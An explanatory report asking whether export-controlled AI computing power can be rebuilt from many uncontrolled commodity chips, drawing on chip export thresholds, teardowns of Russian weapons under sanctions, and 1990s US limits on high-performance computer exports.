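# Can restricted AI capability be assembled from many uncontrolled commodity chips?

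## What do compute rules restrict, and what would it mean to assemble it from ordinary chips?

Compute governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence by regulating the computing power it uses. Building a modern AI system takes an enormous amount of computation, most of which runs on specialised processors from a few companies. Since October 2022, the United States has required licences to export the fastest of these processors to China and some other countries. The European Union and California have since imposed legal duties on developers of AI models built with more than a set amount of computation.

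These rules do not restrict most of the world's chips. A company or state laboratory that cannot get a licence for data-centre GPUs may still be able to get thousands of gaming cards or a stock of older chips, or may already own servers at a dozen sites. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are chips first built to draw images that also turned out to suit AI, and the data-centre kind has large, fast memory and fast links to other chips. Enough uncontrolled chips would match the listed computing power of any cluster that the rules deny. Whether they would match it in use is harder to determine, and depends partly on engineering and partly on what exactly the law measures.

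### What the hardware has to do

Current AI models are neural networks, which consist of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and instructions for combining them with an input. Training sets those numbers. The computer runs data through the network, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts every parameter slightly, and repeats this many times. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Each use takes far less computation than training, and an operator can run many copies of the model at once.

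A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication. Total FLOP gives the size of a training run, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) gives the speed of a chip. The two are related simply:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real run achieves. The American chip designer NVIDIA says that Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model, needed 2,048 of its A100 chips for eight weeks. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the run would have totalled about 3 × 10^24 FLOP at full speed. The actual total was lower because no run keeps every chip at its peak.

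Besides speed, a chip needs enough memory, which determines how much of a model it can hold. A parameter in 16-bit format takes two bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes (GB). The H200, a data-centre GPU that NVIDIA lists with 141 GB of memory, can just hold it. The older H100 has 80 GB, so the model has to be split across two of them. Training takes several times more memory, since the chips must also store the corrections they compute for each parameter.

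Memory bandwidth is the rate at which those numbers travel from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. The H200's bandwidth is 4.8 terabytes per second, enough to read the 140 GB model about 34 times each second. A standard model has to use all its parameters once to write each token (a word or a piece of one), so a single conversation on this chip cannot run faster than about 34 tokens per second, although the arithmetic circuits alone would allow about 7,000. Operators recover much of the idle capacity by serving many conversations together, but a chip with fast circuits and slow memory can still perform worse than its arithmetic speed suggests.

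Interconnect means the links over which chips exchange data while working on one task. Counting both directions, NVIDIA's NVLink carries 900 GB per second on the H100, while PCIe, the standard slot connection in ordinary computers, carries 128 GB per second. NVIDIA describes PCIe as a bottleneck for the largest models. Sending the 140 GB model one way would take about 0.3 seconds over NVLink, 2.2 seconds over PCIe and nearly 19 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second internet line.

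### How US law rates a chip

American export law compresses a chip's speed into one number, total processing performance (TPP). The definition stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

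MacTOPS is the number of trillions of times per second that the chip can, at its peak, multiply two numbers and add a third. The TPP formula doubles MacTOPS because the industry counts that step as two operations. In practice, TPP is the chip's advertised speed in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in each input.

For example, NVIDIA's specification for the H200 gives 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, but that figure assumes sparsity, a technique that lets the chip skip zeros. Lockwood, in *peak FLOPS*, points out that the chip does no extra arithmetic in this mode, because two of every four values are zero and NVIDIA counts the skipped work as done. The legal formula uses the speed without sparsity, which is half the advertised speed, or 989.5 trillion operations per second. Multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832. The 8-bit figure gives the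 same TPP, since the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. Where formats give different results, the highest one counts.

Lockwood also shows how such a peak figure is calculated. The H100, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H200, contains 528 units for multiplying tables of numbers. Each unit performs 1,024 operations per clock tick, and the clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second, for a total of 989 trillion operations per second. The calculation doesn't include memory or links, so the H100 and the H200 have the same TPP, although the H200 has 76% more memory and reads it 43% faster.

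### Thresholds for chips, clusters and training runs

Governments apply limits of this sort at three levels. The main values in force in December 2026 are these:

| Level | What the rule measures | Value | Effect of reaching or passing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip (US entry 3A090) | TPP, and TPP per square millimetre | TPP of 4,800; or 1,600 with a density of 5.92 | Export licence for China and other listed destinations |
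| Chip for China or Macau (US, January 2026) | TPP and memory bandwidth | TPP of 21,000, or 6,500 GB/s | Presumption that the licence will be denied |
| Cluster (US "supercomputer") | Peak speed within 41,600 cubic feet | 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits | Licence for certain items going into such a machine in China |
| Training run (EU AI Act) | Total FLOP | More than 10^25 | Added duties for the developer |
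| Training run (California SB 53) | Total FLOP | More than 10^26 | Duties for the developer |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) gave the chip entry, 3A090, roughly its present form when it replaced an earlier four-part test. The entry's second criterion, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced silicon. An H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. Density matters for combining chips because it brings in small processors that would make good building blocks. A 300-square-millimetre data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,800 is far below the 4,800 TPP threshold, but it needs the same licence as an H100 because its density is 6. Another paragraph of the entry covers a range of weaker data-centre chips. Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as gaming GPUs, are outside the entry unless their TPP reaches 4,800.

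How much a licence requirement restricts exports depends on the policy for granting licences, which the US relaxed for some chips sold to China at the start of 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now review applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200, which the rule names as an example, reaches about three-quarters of each limit.

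Several conditions apply. The exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer as a result, and must have an independent US laboratory test each shipment. Total exports of a product to China and Macau, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers. Military users may not have the chips, either directly or by remote access. Exporters must also report each chip's interconnect bandwidth, but the rule does not limit it. Chinese buyers' access to chips has changed since 2024, when the H200 was restricted. Access to it now depends on a licensing decision, and the firm restrictions start above that chip.

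The cluster threshold is older. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) first restricted AI chips, it also restricted items meant for a "supercomputer" in China. The accounting firm KPMG defines this as a system with a peak of 100 petaflops (10^17 operations per second) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet or less, about the volume of a hall 20 metres square with a three-metre ceiling. Going by the H200's peak 64-bit speed, about 1,500 of them in that space would qualify. Those number formats are used more in scientific simulation than in AI, where 16 bits or fewer are common.

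A definition limited to a single room makes sense if a powerful machine has to stand in one place. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "cluster" more broadly, for any amount of computing power that works as a single system, even when its parts are far apart. US law took a step in that direction in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a licence requirement applies when one data centre or several linked ones supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total.

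Thresholds for training runs instead apply to the model, and they trigger duties without forbidding anything. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must then assess and reduce the risks. California's SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That count includes the original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

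Performing 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would take 13,000 H200s running at peak speed, and considerably more at realistic utilisation. A tenth as many chips would reach the European threshold in the same time. Neither law distinguishes between kinds of chip, so an operation on a gaming card counts the same as one on an H200.

### Why regulators chose computing power

An AI system also needs data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can control hardware more effectively than data, algorithms or trained models, which anyone can copy easily. Large-scale AI is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can withhold them. Computing power is easy to measure and report. A few firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the supply of the lithography machines that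 print the most advanced circuits.

All of this holds best for high-end data-centre AI chips, which the paper focuses on, and less well for ordinary chips. Ten chips with a TPP of 1,583 have about the same total TPP as an H200, but an inspector can learn little from that total about what the ten can do together. Servers spread over many sites do not show up as one large consumer of electricity. A seller can refuse a single buyer of data-centre equipment far more easily than it can keep a mass-market product out of one country. Only the narrow supply chain is largely the same for ordinary chips, since the big GPU designers also sell to gamers.

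Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone, mainly to protect privacy and keep power from concentrating. That advice is easy to follow if dangerous capability requires industrial amounts of specialised hardware. If ordinary chips could be combined into an equivalent, governments would have to choose between extending controls to goods that households own and accepting that people can get around the controls. The paper also lists other weaknesses of compute rules: better algorithms and hardware, narrow models that are dangerous despite needing little computation, and the incentive that any control creates to evade it. The California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) raises a similar concern in its finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose catastrophic risk and need further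 legislation.

### Substitution, aggregation and repurposing

People who doubt that the controls can hold often have different workarounds in mind. Substitution means replacing each restricted part with an ordinary one, as when a weapon's designer uses a consumer microcontroller instead of the usual military-grade part. It succeeds if the ordinary part is good enough for the job, and the number of parts hardly matters. Aggregation means combining many weaker chips to match the total computing power of a few restricted ones. Its success depends on memory and interconnect, because the chips have to cooperate on a task that none of them could finish alone.

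Repurposing means using hardware or a finished model for something other than what it was sold or released for. Repurposing hardware often overlaps with aggregation, as when someone trains a language model on a room full of gaming cards. Repurposing a finished model is different because the developer has already done the training. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, and adapting one takes only enough hardware to run or adjust it, so limits on chips restrict this only weakly.

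A drone full of consumer electronics shows that substitution works for drones, but it provides almost no evidence on whether chips can be aggregated to train a large model.

Training across several places also comes in two forms. In distributed training, one coordinator runs a single training job across several distant sites, typically its own data centres. It can buy matching chips, lease fast lines between the sites and trust every machine. Decentralised training uses hardware that many independent parties contribute, usually over the internet. Participants join and drop out, their chips differ, and some may return wrong results by accident or on purpose. A technique that lets a large company link two data centres may therefore be of little use to a thousand volunteers. The legal position also differs, because a regulator can contact the company, whereas a loose network may have no one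 in charge.

### Commodity, uncontrolled and scattered

"Ordinary chips" can mean three things, which many discussions conflate. Commodity chips are sold in volume on the open market. Uncontrolled chips are those that a particular buyer can import without an individual licence under the rules in force on a given date. Scattered chips are spread across many locations.

Chips can be commodities, uncontrolled or scattered without being all three. A top gaming card with a TPP above 4,800 is a commodity but still falls under US controls. A custom processor that a cloud company designs for its own use may be below every threshold without ever being on sale. Ten thousand older GPUs in one warehouse may be uncontrolled, but they are not scattered. H100s in three countries working on one model are scattered, but they are not ordinary chips.

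Whether a chip is uncontrolled also depends on the buyer. A Chinese company needs a licence for an H200 wherever it plans to use the chip, but an American company generally does not need one to put the same chip in Singapore. The exporter must still report that sale.

Training a model across three continents on rented H100s shows that distance can be overcome with data-centre GPUs. It is little evidence that gaming cards would work, because their smaller memory and slower links would cause trouble even in a single room. A good result from a warehouse of gaming cards would still leave open whether the same cards could work from a thousand homes. A buyer who cannot get a licence may have to deal with gaming cards, long distances and a mixture of chips that run at different speeds all at once.

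## What do captured weapons show about ordinary electronics under sanctions?

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies restricted sales of electronics to Russia, but Russia has kept firing missiles and drones full of American, European and Asian parts. Ukrainian agencies and outside researchers have opened hundreds of these weapons. Their findings help test whether a determined buyer can always manage with whatever is on general sale, and whether limits on AI chips will therefore fail too.

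### How a teardown works

Investigators collect a weapon or its wreckage, open the housings and photograph the circuit boards. Most chips have printed markings, such as the maker's logo, a part number and sometimes a date code. They can look up the part number in the maker's catalogue to find out what the chip does. A diode with the date code 2607 was made in the seventh week of 2026.

*Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine*, by Conflict Armament Research and the export-control specialist David Hayes (2025), describes a careful version of this method. Field teams from Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, photograph each part where they find it, enter its markings in a database and ask the manufacturer to trace the sale. Between February 2022 and April 2025, they sent more than 1,500 such requests about Russian,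 Iranian and North Korean missiles and drones.

The date codes on a weapon's parts show the earliest it could have been assembled, since it cannot be older than its newest part. Conflict Armament Research's *North Korean missile relies on recent electronic components* (2024) uses these codes to conclude that a ballistic missile that hit Kharkiv on 2 January 2024 could not have been assembled before March 2023. The codes don't show when the parts were bought. A factory may have bought a chip made in 2019 that same year or years later. Many parts also lack a readable code, including about half of those in the Kharkiv missile.

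The brand is also a weaker clue than it seems, because many chip companies only design their products and pay factories in other countries to make them, and some of the parts in Russian weapons are counterfeits. The markings on a chip do not show who sold it or for how much. The wreckage is not a random sample either. The teams reach only a portion of what falls, and its condition varies so much that they cannot always compare two missiles part by part.

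### What the first large study found

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, published the first large study, *Silicon Lifeline*, in August 2022. Byrne, Somerville and colleagues concluded from captured and spent equipment that Russia's decades-long military modernisation had depended on foreign microelectronics. Reuters reported that the researchers examined 27 weapons and military systems and found more than 450 foreign components, about two-thirds of them from US companies (*Russian weapons in Ukraine are powered by hundreds of Western parts*, HeraldLIVE). Analog Devices and Texas Instruments, both American, accounted for nearly a quarter of the Western parts. The 9M727, a cruise missile that flies low to avoid radar, contained 31 foreign components.

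Nearly all of these parts were commodities. Many cost a few dollars, also go into household goods such as microwaves, and were under no export control. But more than 80 of the chips had needed a US licence for shipment to Russia since at least 2014.

That distinction became sharper after the invasion. The EU, Japan, the UK and the US drew up a Common High Priority List of goods that Russian weapons makers need, which now covers 50 customs categories. The list is a warning to exporters, and the goods on it already fall under sanctions or export controls. When Conflict Armament Research and Hayes compared it with the parts in three weapon types, it covered more than 90% of them. So a microcontroller that costs a few dollars may be an ordinary product almost everywhere but restricted for a Russian buyer. The newer teardowns are therefore mainly evidence that cheap mass-market goods get past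 restrictions, and much weaker evidence on whether a weapons maker could do without restricted goods.

Conflict Armament Research and Hayes report no direct evidence that Russian forces were taking chips out of dishwashers and refrigerators for use in missiles. The claim is popular, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, made it at a Senate hearing in May 2022. Missiles and appliances do use some of the same kinds of chip, but that doesn't show that the chips in missiles came from appliances.

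### The record up to 2026

Iranian drones depend almost entirely on imported components. The Shahed 136 is a one-way attack drone that Iran designed and Russia now builds in large numbers as the Geran-2. Conflict Armament Research documented nearly 2,000 components in 20 drones of this type and identified the brand of more than 1,400. All but 15 of those were foreign to both Iran and Russia. One drone that Ukraine recovered in April 2023 contained a part from January of the same year.

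North Korea has been under United Nations sanctions since 2006. The missile from Kharkiv still contained more than 290 foreign electronic components of 50 different models, and companies incorporated in the United States accounted for three-quarters of them. More than 75% of the readable date codes fell between 2021 and 2023. Investigators have found no sign that North Korea makes its own chips for weapons.

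The Shahed also illustrates a weakness of thresholds, because it achieves many of the effects of a cruise missile while staying below the line for the strictest export controls. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement among exporting countries, reserves those controls for systems that can carry 500 kilograms further than 300 kilometres. A Shahed can reportedly fly 2,000 kilometres, but its payload is too light for that category, so governments have more discretion over exports. Hayes notes that very few of its components met the regime's criteria. Still, Hayes judges that the regime has largely worked for the small set of items it was meant to control. Limits on AI computing might likewise hold for the best chips while missing what people can do with lesser ones.

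In a sample of 3,211 components, about 36% of those from Russian missiles were Russian, against 7% of those from Russian drones. The clearest sign of a shift toward Russian parts came from a Kh-69, a recent air-launched cruise missile that Ukraine recovered in August 2024. Russian parts made up 29% of its components from 2021, 90% of those from 2023 and 94% of those from 2024. The factory had evidently combined older foreign chips with newer Russian ones. For one kind of transistor, 30 of 39 were Russian, compared with 20 of 71 voltage converters. Neither part does any computing, so this one missile is weak evidence that Russia can replace foreign processors.

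By contrast, Russia began switching to domestic parts in 2023 for the Kalibr, a cruise missile it launches from ships. Ukrainian News' *"Brains" of Kalibr cruise missile now contain more russian-made components* relays an earlier report in The Economist that Russian parts were replacing Western ones in the missile's guidance electronics. By June 2026 the trend had reversed, according to Euromaidan Press' *We have guidance at home* (2026), which cites Ukraine's defence ministry as saying that foreign parts again make up more than 80–90% of the missile's homing boards. The ministry thinks the switch to Russian parts may have worsened the missile's performance. Ukraine is at war with Russia and campaigns for tighter sanctions, so its explanation should be treated with caution, but the markings on the parts are less of a concern because outsiders can inspect them.

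Ukraine publishes much of this material in an open database on its War & Sanctions portal. The database started with more than 2,000 parts, according to NACP, the Ukrainian anti-corruption agency that launched it. It held 5,534 parts from 190 weapons in March 2026 (DroneXL, 2026) and 5,816 from 202 in August (ArmyInform, *Foreign Technology Is Killing Ukrainians*, 2026). The average stayed at about 29 parts per weapon, so the total grew because investigators opened more weapons, and it doesn't measure whether Russia's dependence is rising.

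Counts of foreign parts in a single type of weapon are hardly more reliable as evidence of a trend. RUSI found 31 foreign components in a Kh-101, a long-range cruise missile, in 2022. Ukraine's security service found 59 Western ones in the Kh-101 that struck a children's hospital in Kyiv in July 2024, and says that the type can contain up to 250, according to Ukrinform's *Russian Kh-101 missile may contain up to 250 parts of Western production*. The count depends on how much of the missile survives, which production series it belongs to, and whether investigators count every chip or only each distinct model. For the Geran-4, a jet-powered successor to the Shahed, Ukraine's foreign minister spoke of more than 46 foreign parts, as h.ua's *Сибіга* (2026) reports, while a Ukrainian intelligence report from the same month listed nearly 100.

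The manufacturing dates of captured parts are more informative than the number of parts. *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (Yurchenko, 2026) describes an intelligence report on a Geran-4 that Ukraine shot down in August 2026. Twelve of its parts had readable dates. Seven were made in 2026, three in 2025 and two in 2024. One was a microcontroller that the Franco-Italian company STMicroelectronics had apparently made in February. STMicroelectronics did not comment on the part but said that it has no operations in Russia and runs a trade compliance programme. The twelve parts are too recent to have come from a pre-war stockpile, but they cannot establish the age of the rest of the nearly 100 parts.

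### AI computers inside the weapons

Since 2025 investigators have also found small AI computers in captured weapons. The most common is the Jetson Orin, which combines a GPU, a general-purpose processor and memory on one circuit board. NVIDIA makes it mainly for robots and smart cameras. In these weapons it only runs inference.

The V2U, a Russian attack drone, has a Chinese minicomputer built around a Jetson Orin, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*. NVIDIA sells the Jetson Orin module to developers and students for $249. The drone has only one satellite-navigation module, probably because Ukraine jams the signals, and presumably navigates instead by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* reports Ukrainian intelligence's claim that the drone can also identify and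 attack targets without an operator. Tom's Hardware reports that a version of the Shahed also contains a Jetson Orin.

In August 2026, *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* (Levytska, 2026) reported that investigators had identified the same product, a Jetson Orin, in a much more expensive weapon, the new S-71 air-launched cruise missile. The evidence about its function is weaker than for the V2U, because Ukrainian intelligence said only that the part "may indicate" the use of AI, and the software it ran cannot be determined from the circuit board alone. OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* identifies the unit as an Orin NX with 16 GB of memory. NVIDIA released that model in 2023, a year after closing its Russian offices, so it cannot have come from Russia's prewar stock.

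NVIDIA launched the Orin NX with an advertised speed of 100 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, but TPP is calculated without it, so the module's TPP is about 400, a twelfth of the main US export-control threshold for chips. On paper, about 40 of these modules match the TPP of one H200.

### What sanctions cost Russia

Sanctions that don't stop a flow of goods can still reduce it, raise prices or lower quality. The best evidence on quantities comes from customs records. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade sanctions*, combined these records with company accounts, railway shipments and government contracts, and compared sanctioned goods with others before and after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia's imports of the sanctioned products fell by 27% through 2023, even after counting goods that arrived through third countries. Firms that had relied on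 those imports lost 14% of their output. Military suppliers suffered similar losses, and competitors did not make up for the lost output.

Figures for electronics and other goods on the high-priority list vary more. In *Monitoring the Impact of Sanctions on the Russian Economy*, Astrov, Teti and colleagues (2024) estimated that in 2023 Russia obtained between 60% and 170% of its 2021 supply. They argued that the sanctions work largely by making Russia replace high-quality Western goods with worse ones. But in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, written for a research institute at the Kyiv School of Economics, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) find that the value of Russia's imports of these goods fell by more than half for an extended period. China now supplies about three-quarters of them.

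Russia also pays more for these goods. In 2025 it paid China about four times what China's other customers paid, a premium of about 300%. The premium was smallest for chips and other electronics, and particularly high for the computer-controlled machine tools that Russia needs to make weapons parts. Across all its suppliers, Russia paid less than 50% above world prices for most of the war. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that the results depend heavily on how one averages prices, and they make no claim about causes.

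Korhonen and Simola (2025), in *From sanctions to price surges*, also found that prices of sanctioned goods rose, often drastically, even when the seller's country had imposed no sanctions. Between 2021 and 2024, Chinese prices for export-controlled goods rose by 87% for Russia and by 9% for other buyers, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025). Price rises can hide a shortage. Over the same years, Chinese sales of ball bearings to Russia grew by 76% in value while the number of bearings fell by 13% (Fortune, 2025).

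Russian weapons production still rose. NAKO, a Ukrainian anti-corruption organisation, reports that Russia attacked with 120 Shaheds in December 2022 and more than 5,000 in December 2025. Military officials put Russia's output of ballistic and high-speed missiles at over 100 a month, according to *US tech found in Russian ballistic missiles* (Livingstone, 2026). Date codes on parts also show few signs of long delays, since parts made in February 2026 were found in a drone that crashed that August.

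Weapons output can grow while imports shrink because weapons use so few chips. Ukraine's security service says a Shahed contains at most 400 Western electronic components. Building 5,000 drones a month would therefore take at most two million parts, many of which cost only a few dollars each. If the price of a five-dollar chip quadruples, 400 of them add $6,000 to the cost of a drone. An army at war can pay that, and it can supply its weapons factories first and leave civilian industry short.

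High-quality parts are harder to get. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, told reporters that American parts are the most common in ballistic missiles because these are "especially demanding in terms of quality". A Ukrainian military researcher quoted in Odessa Journal saw a shift from general civilian chips to specialised ones in debris from 2024 and 2025. Along with the Kalibr's return to foreign electronics, this suggests that makers of the more demanding weapons use ordinary parts until they can get better ones again.

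### From drones to large AI models

Ordinary parts suffice in a drone because each weapon needs few chips, and their tasks require far less than a modern consumer chip can do. Even the Kh-69 missile yielded only about 800 intact components, most of which performed a small, separate task. Manufacturers also make these parts in such volume for civilian customers that military demand is barely noticeable.

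All of this also holds for a small AI model on a drone, which needs only one module. A compact network for spotting objects takes roughly 30 billion operations per image, so analysing 30 images a second takes about one trillion operations per second, or 2% of the Orin NX's peak without sparsity. Real programs run well below the peak, but the module still has ample capacity. Because the modules are consumer products that robotics firms and students buy around the world, the supply condition also holds, though less securely than for a voltage regulator. The modules fall below the TPP of 4,800 at which the rule starts, so the rule does not prevent this use.

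Training a large model fails the first two conditions. A developer would need about half a million Jetson modules to replace the 13,000 H200s that could perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Russia would need more than eight years to launch that many Shaheds at its December 2025 rate. The main obstacle, though, is that the chips in a training run have to keep exchanging results, whereas 5,000 drones with one module each do 5,000 separate jobs. One failed or slow chip can hold up all the others in a training run, but Russia loses only one drone if a module fails.

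Supply is a more open question. Gaming GPUs sell by the million, as microcontrollers do, and a buyer might well find enough of them. But the ease with which five-dollar chips reach Russia is a poor guide to how easily a buyer without a licence could get H200s. An EU manufacturer whose relay turned up in a North Korean missile told investigators that it could not control such a product because the relay has many civilian uses, passes through many distributors, has no serial number, and can be resold online by anyone. Data-centre GPUs cost tens of thousands of dollars each and a large training run needs thousands of them, so sellers and governments have far more reason to track each shipment. Markups would also matter more, since paying four times the usual price for 13,000 data-centre GPUs would add hundreds of millions of dollars.

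Using a slower chip that calculates correctly does not make a trained model worse, whereas using a worse part does make a missile worse, as may have happened with the Kalibr. If the slower chips can work together at all, training should produce much the same model, but take longer and cost more in electricity. Lost accuracy in Russian missiles is therefore no evidence that models trained on ordinary chips would be inferior.

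### Could policy still have cut the supply?

RUSI concluded from its teardowns that Russia's military could not function without imports and that governments had been slow to exploit this. It argued that Western governments could permanently weaken Russia's forces by tightening export controls, closing down Russia's covert purchasing and keeping friendly states from making sensitive components for it. People often draw almost the opposite lesson from the teardowns, that sanctions cannot work.

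There was good evidence that Russian weapons depended on the same few parts. In 2022 Conflict Armament Research found that Russian cruise missiles all used the same foreign components for satellite navigation, and that a Kh-101 and a Ka-52 attack helicopter had identical parts in their on-board computers. If many weapons rely on a narrow set of parts, cutting off those parts does wide damage. Later tracing found that hundreds of separate supply chains led back to a handful of large distributors, which were another weak point.

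Four years later, Russia still needs foreign chips and still gets them, so RUSI was right about the dependence but too hopeful about the remedy. Part of the reason may be that governments have not tried hard enough. Simola (2026) argues in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* that sanctions have constrained Russia's technology and that governments could still tighten them. The 14% fall in output at exposed firms also suggests that Russia would have made more missiles without sanctions.

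Hayes is more doubtful that longer lists would help. He proposes requiring a licence for any item, listed or not, when the exporter has reason to suspect a forbidden use. He concedes that this would not reach parts from countries outside the arrangement, which he calls a significant and growing problem. This is less of a problem for the most advanced AI chips, because their narrow supply chain lies mostly in countries that cooperate on export controls. RUSI's argument may therefore apply better to chips like the H200 than it has to parts like voltage regulators.

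## Did clusters of ordinary computers defeat earlier export limits?

The closest precedent for combining many uncontrolled chips is a set of American limits on exports of high-performance computers. Sanctions on weapons parts mostly test whether buyers can substitute other parts. In 1991 the US government began using a speed rating to define which computers to restrict. It raised the limit repeatedly, then stopped using that rating for computers in 2006. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the limits were ineffective because buyers could link many uncontrolled machines into a powerful one. That was true by 2000, but single servers on ordinary sale had exceeded the limits several years earlier.

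### How the limits worked

Until the mid-1980s the United States controlled sales of nearly all computers to communist countries. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense departments, describes how the personal computer made this impossible. Factories worldwide were selling millions of small machines through many dealers, so in 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on the first group of them. For the most powerful machines, the United States and Japan at first kept a list of the ten or so fastest models, then switched in 1991 to a rating in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

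For a machine with several processors, the rating was a discounted sum:

rating = R1 + C2 × R2 + C3 × R3 + …

R1 is the speed of the fastest processor, and R2, R3 and so on are the speeds of the others. Each C is a discount for the speed lost when processors work together. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the rule that stopped using the rating for computers, gives a C of 0.75 for processors that share one memory. For processors with separate memories, C falls to 0.30 beyond the 256th processor, and even lower if the links are slow.

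Under the formula, sixteen processors of 1,000 MTOPS each, sharing memory in one machine, would rate 1,000 + 15 × 750 = 12,250 MTOPS. The formula gave no combined figure for sixteen desktop computers on an office network, so they would legally count as sixteen separate machines of 1,000 MTOPS each.

The limit also depended on the destination. From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Tier 2 covered much of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Eastern Europe, and needed one above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Exports to tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, were practically forbidden. The limits for tier 3 changed as follows:

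| Date | Licence needed for tier 3 above |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| Just before August 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
| 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years. The rating that defined a "supercomputer" had already risen from 195 MTOPS in 1991 to 1,500 in 1994. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), officials set the new limits in 2000 by asking the industry what it would be mass-producing within six months. The fastest mass-market processor that August was rated at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, at least 15 times the 1991 supercomputer threshold. Manufacturers expected eight-processor computers of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001, so the government set the limit at 28,000.

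### Ordinary servers passed the limits first

Goodman and colleagues tried to work out the highest performance a determined foreign buyer could get regardless of the rules. They looked at how small a machine was, how many the maker had sold, whether dealers sold it, and whether the owner could upgrade it without help. Computer companies told them that tracking became difficult between about 200 and several thousand units.

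In mid-1995 they put this level at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, about three times the limit then in force. They expected it to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, and more than 16,000 before 2000. Servers with up to 64 processors sharing one memory set this level. A buyer could get a small version below the limit for a few hundred thousand dollars or less and add processor boards later.

The paper considered most clusters impossible to control too, because every part was on general sale and the software was free, but it largely left them out of its estimate. The networks that joined workstations were ten to a hundred times worse in both capacity and delay than the links inside an integrated machine, so a cluster could be excellent for one task and poor for another that required the same total speed.

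India got around the limits for a few years by combining weak chips, until it became easier to buy something faster. Its weather bureau had received an American Cray supercomputer in 1986, but under safeguards that kept other scientists away from it. Indian engineers built their own machine, the Param 8600, from commercially available processors. In 1992 a version with 64 processors had a peak speed of 1.5 billion operations per second, and its makers later installed more than 30 Param systems, some of them in Canada, Germany and Britain. By 1995, American servers that Goodman and colleagues considered impossible to control had overtaken most or all of the machines that India, China and Russia had built.

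The government relied on the Stanford study when it relaxed the limits in 1996. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticised the study for "significant limitations", including a lack of evidence that the machines were uncontrollable. GAO's *Export Controls* testimony added that tier 3 countries could not freely get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. This is a fair objection, because the servers were mostly American and, as Goodman and colleagues acknowledged, how much effort to spend on tracking them was partly a political choice. Their follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), still judged hardware controls viable, "although much weaker than in the past".

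### What GAO found about clusters

Two years later GAO went further than the Stanford study. It reported that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the newest limit. Much of its technical evidence came from Lawrence Livermore, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, which estimated that linking the machines added only 10–30% to their cost. The clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best integrated parallel computers. GAO's report included a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country.

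The 70,000 figure is a listed speed, not a measure of useful work. GAO warned against multiplying one machine's rating by the number of machines, because the result leaves out the time the machines spend handing out tasks and exchanging intermediate results. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, added that a cluster is harder to run than to build. Without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data by hand. Livermore thought this would matter less in India and China, where skilled labour was cheap.

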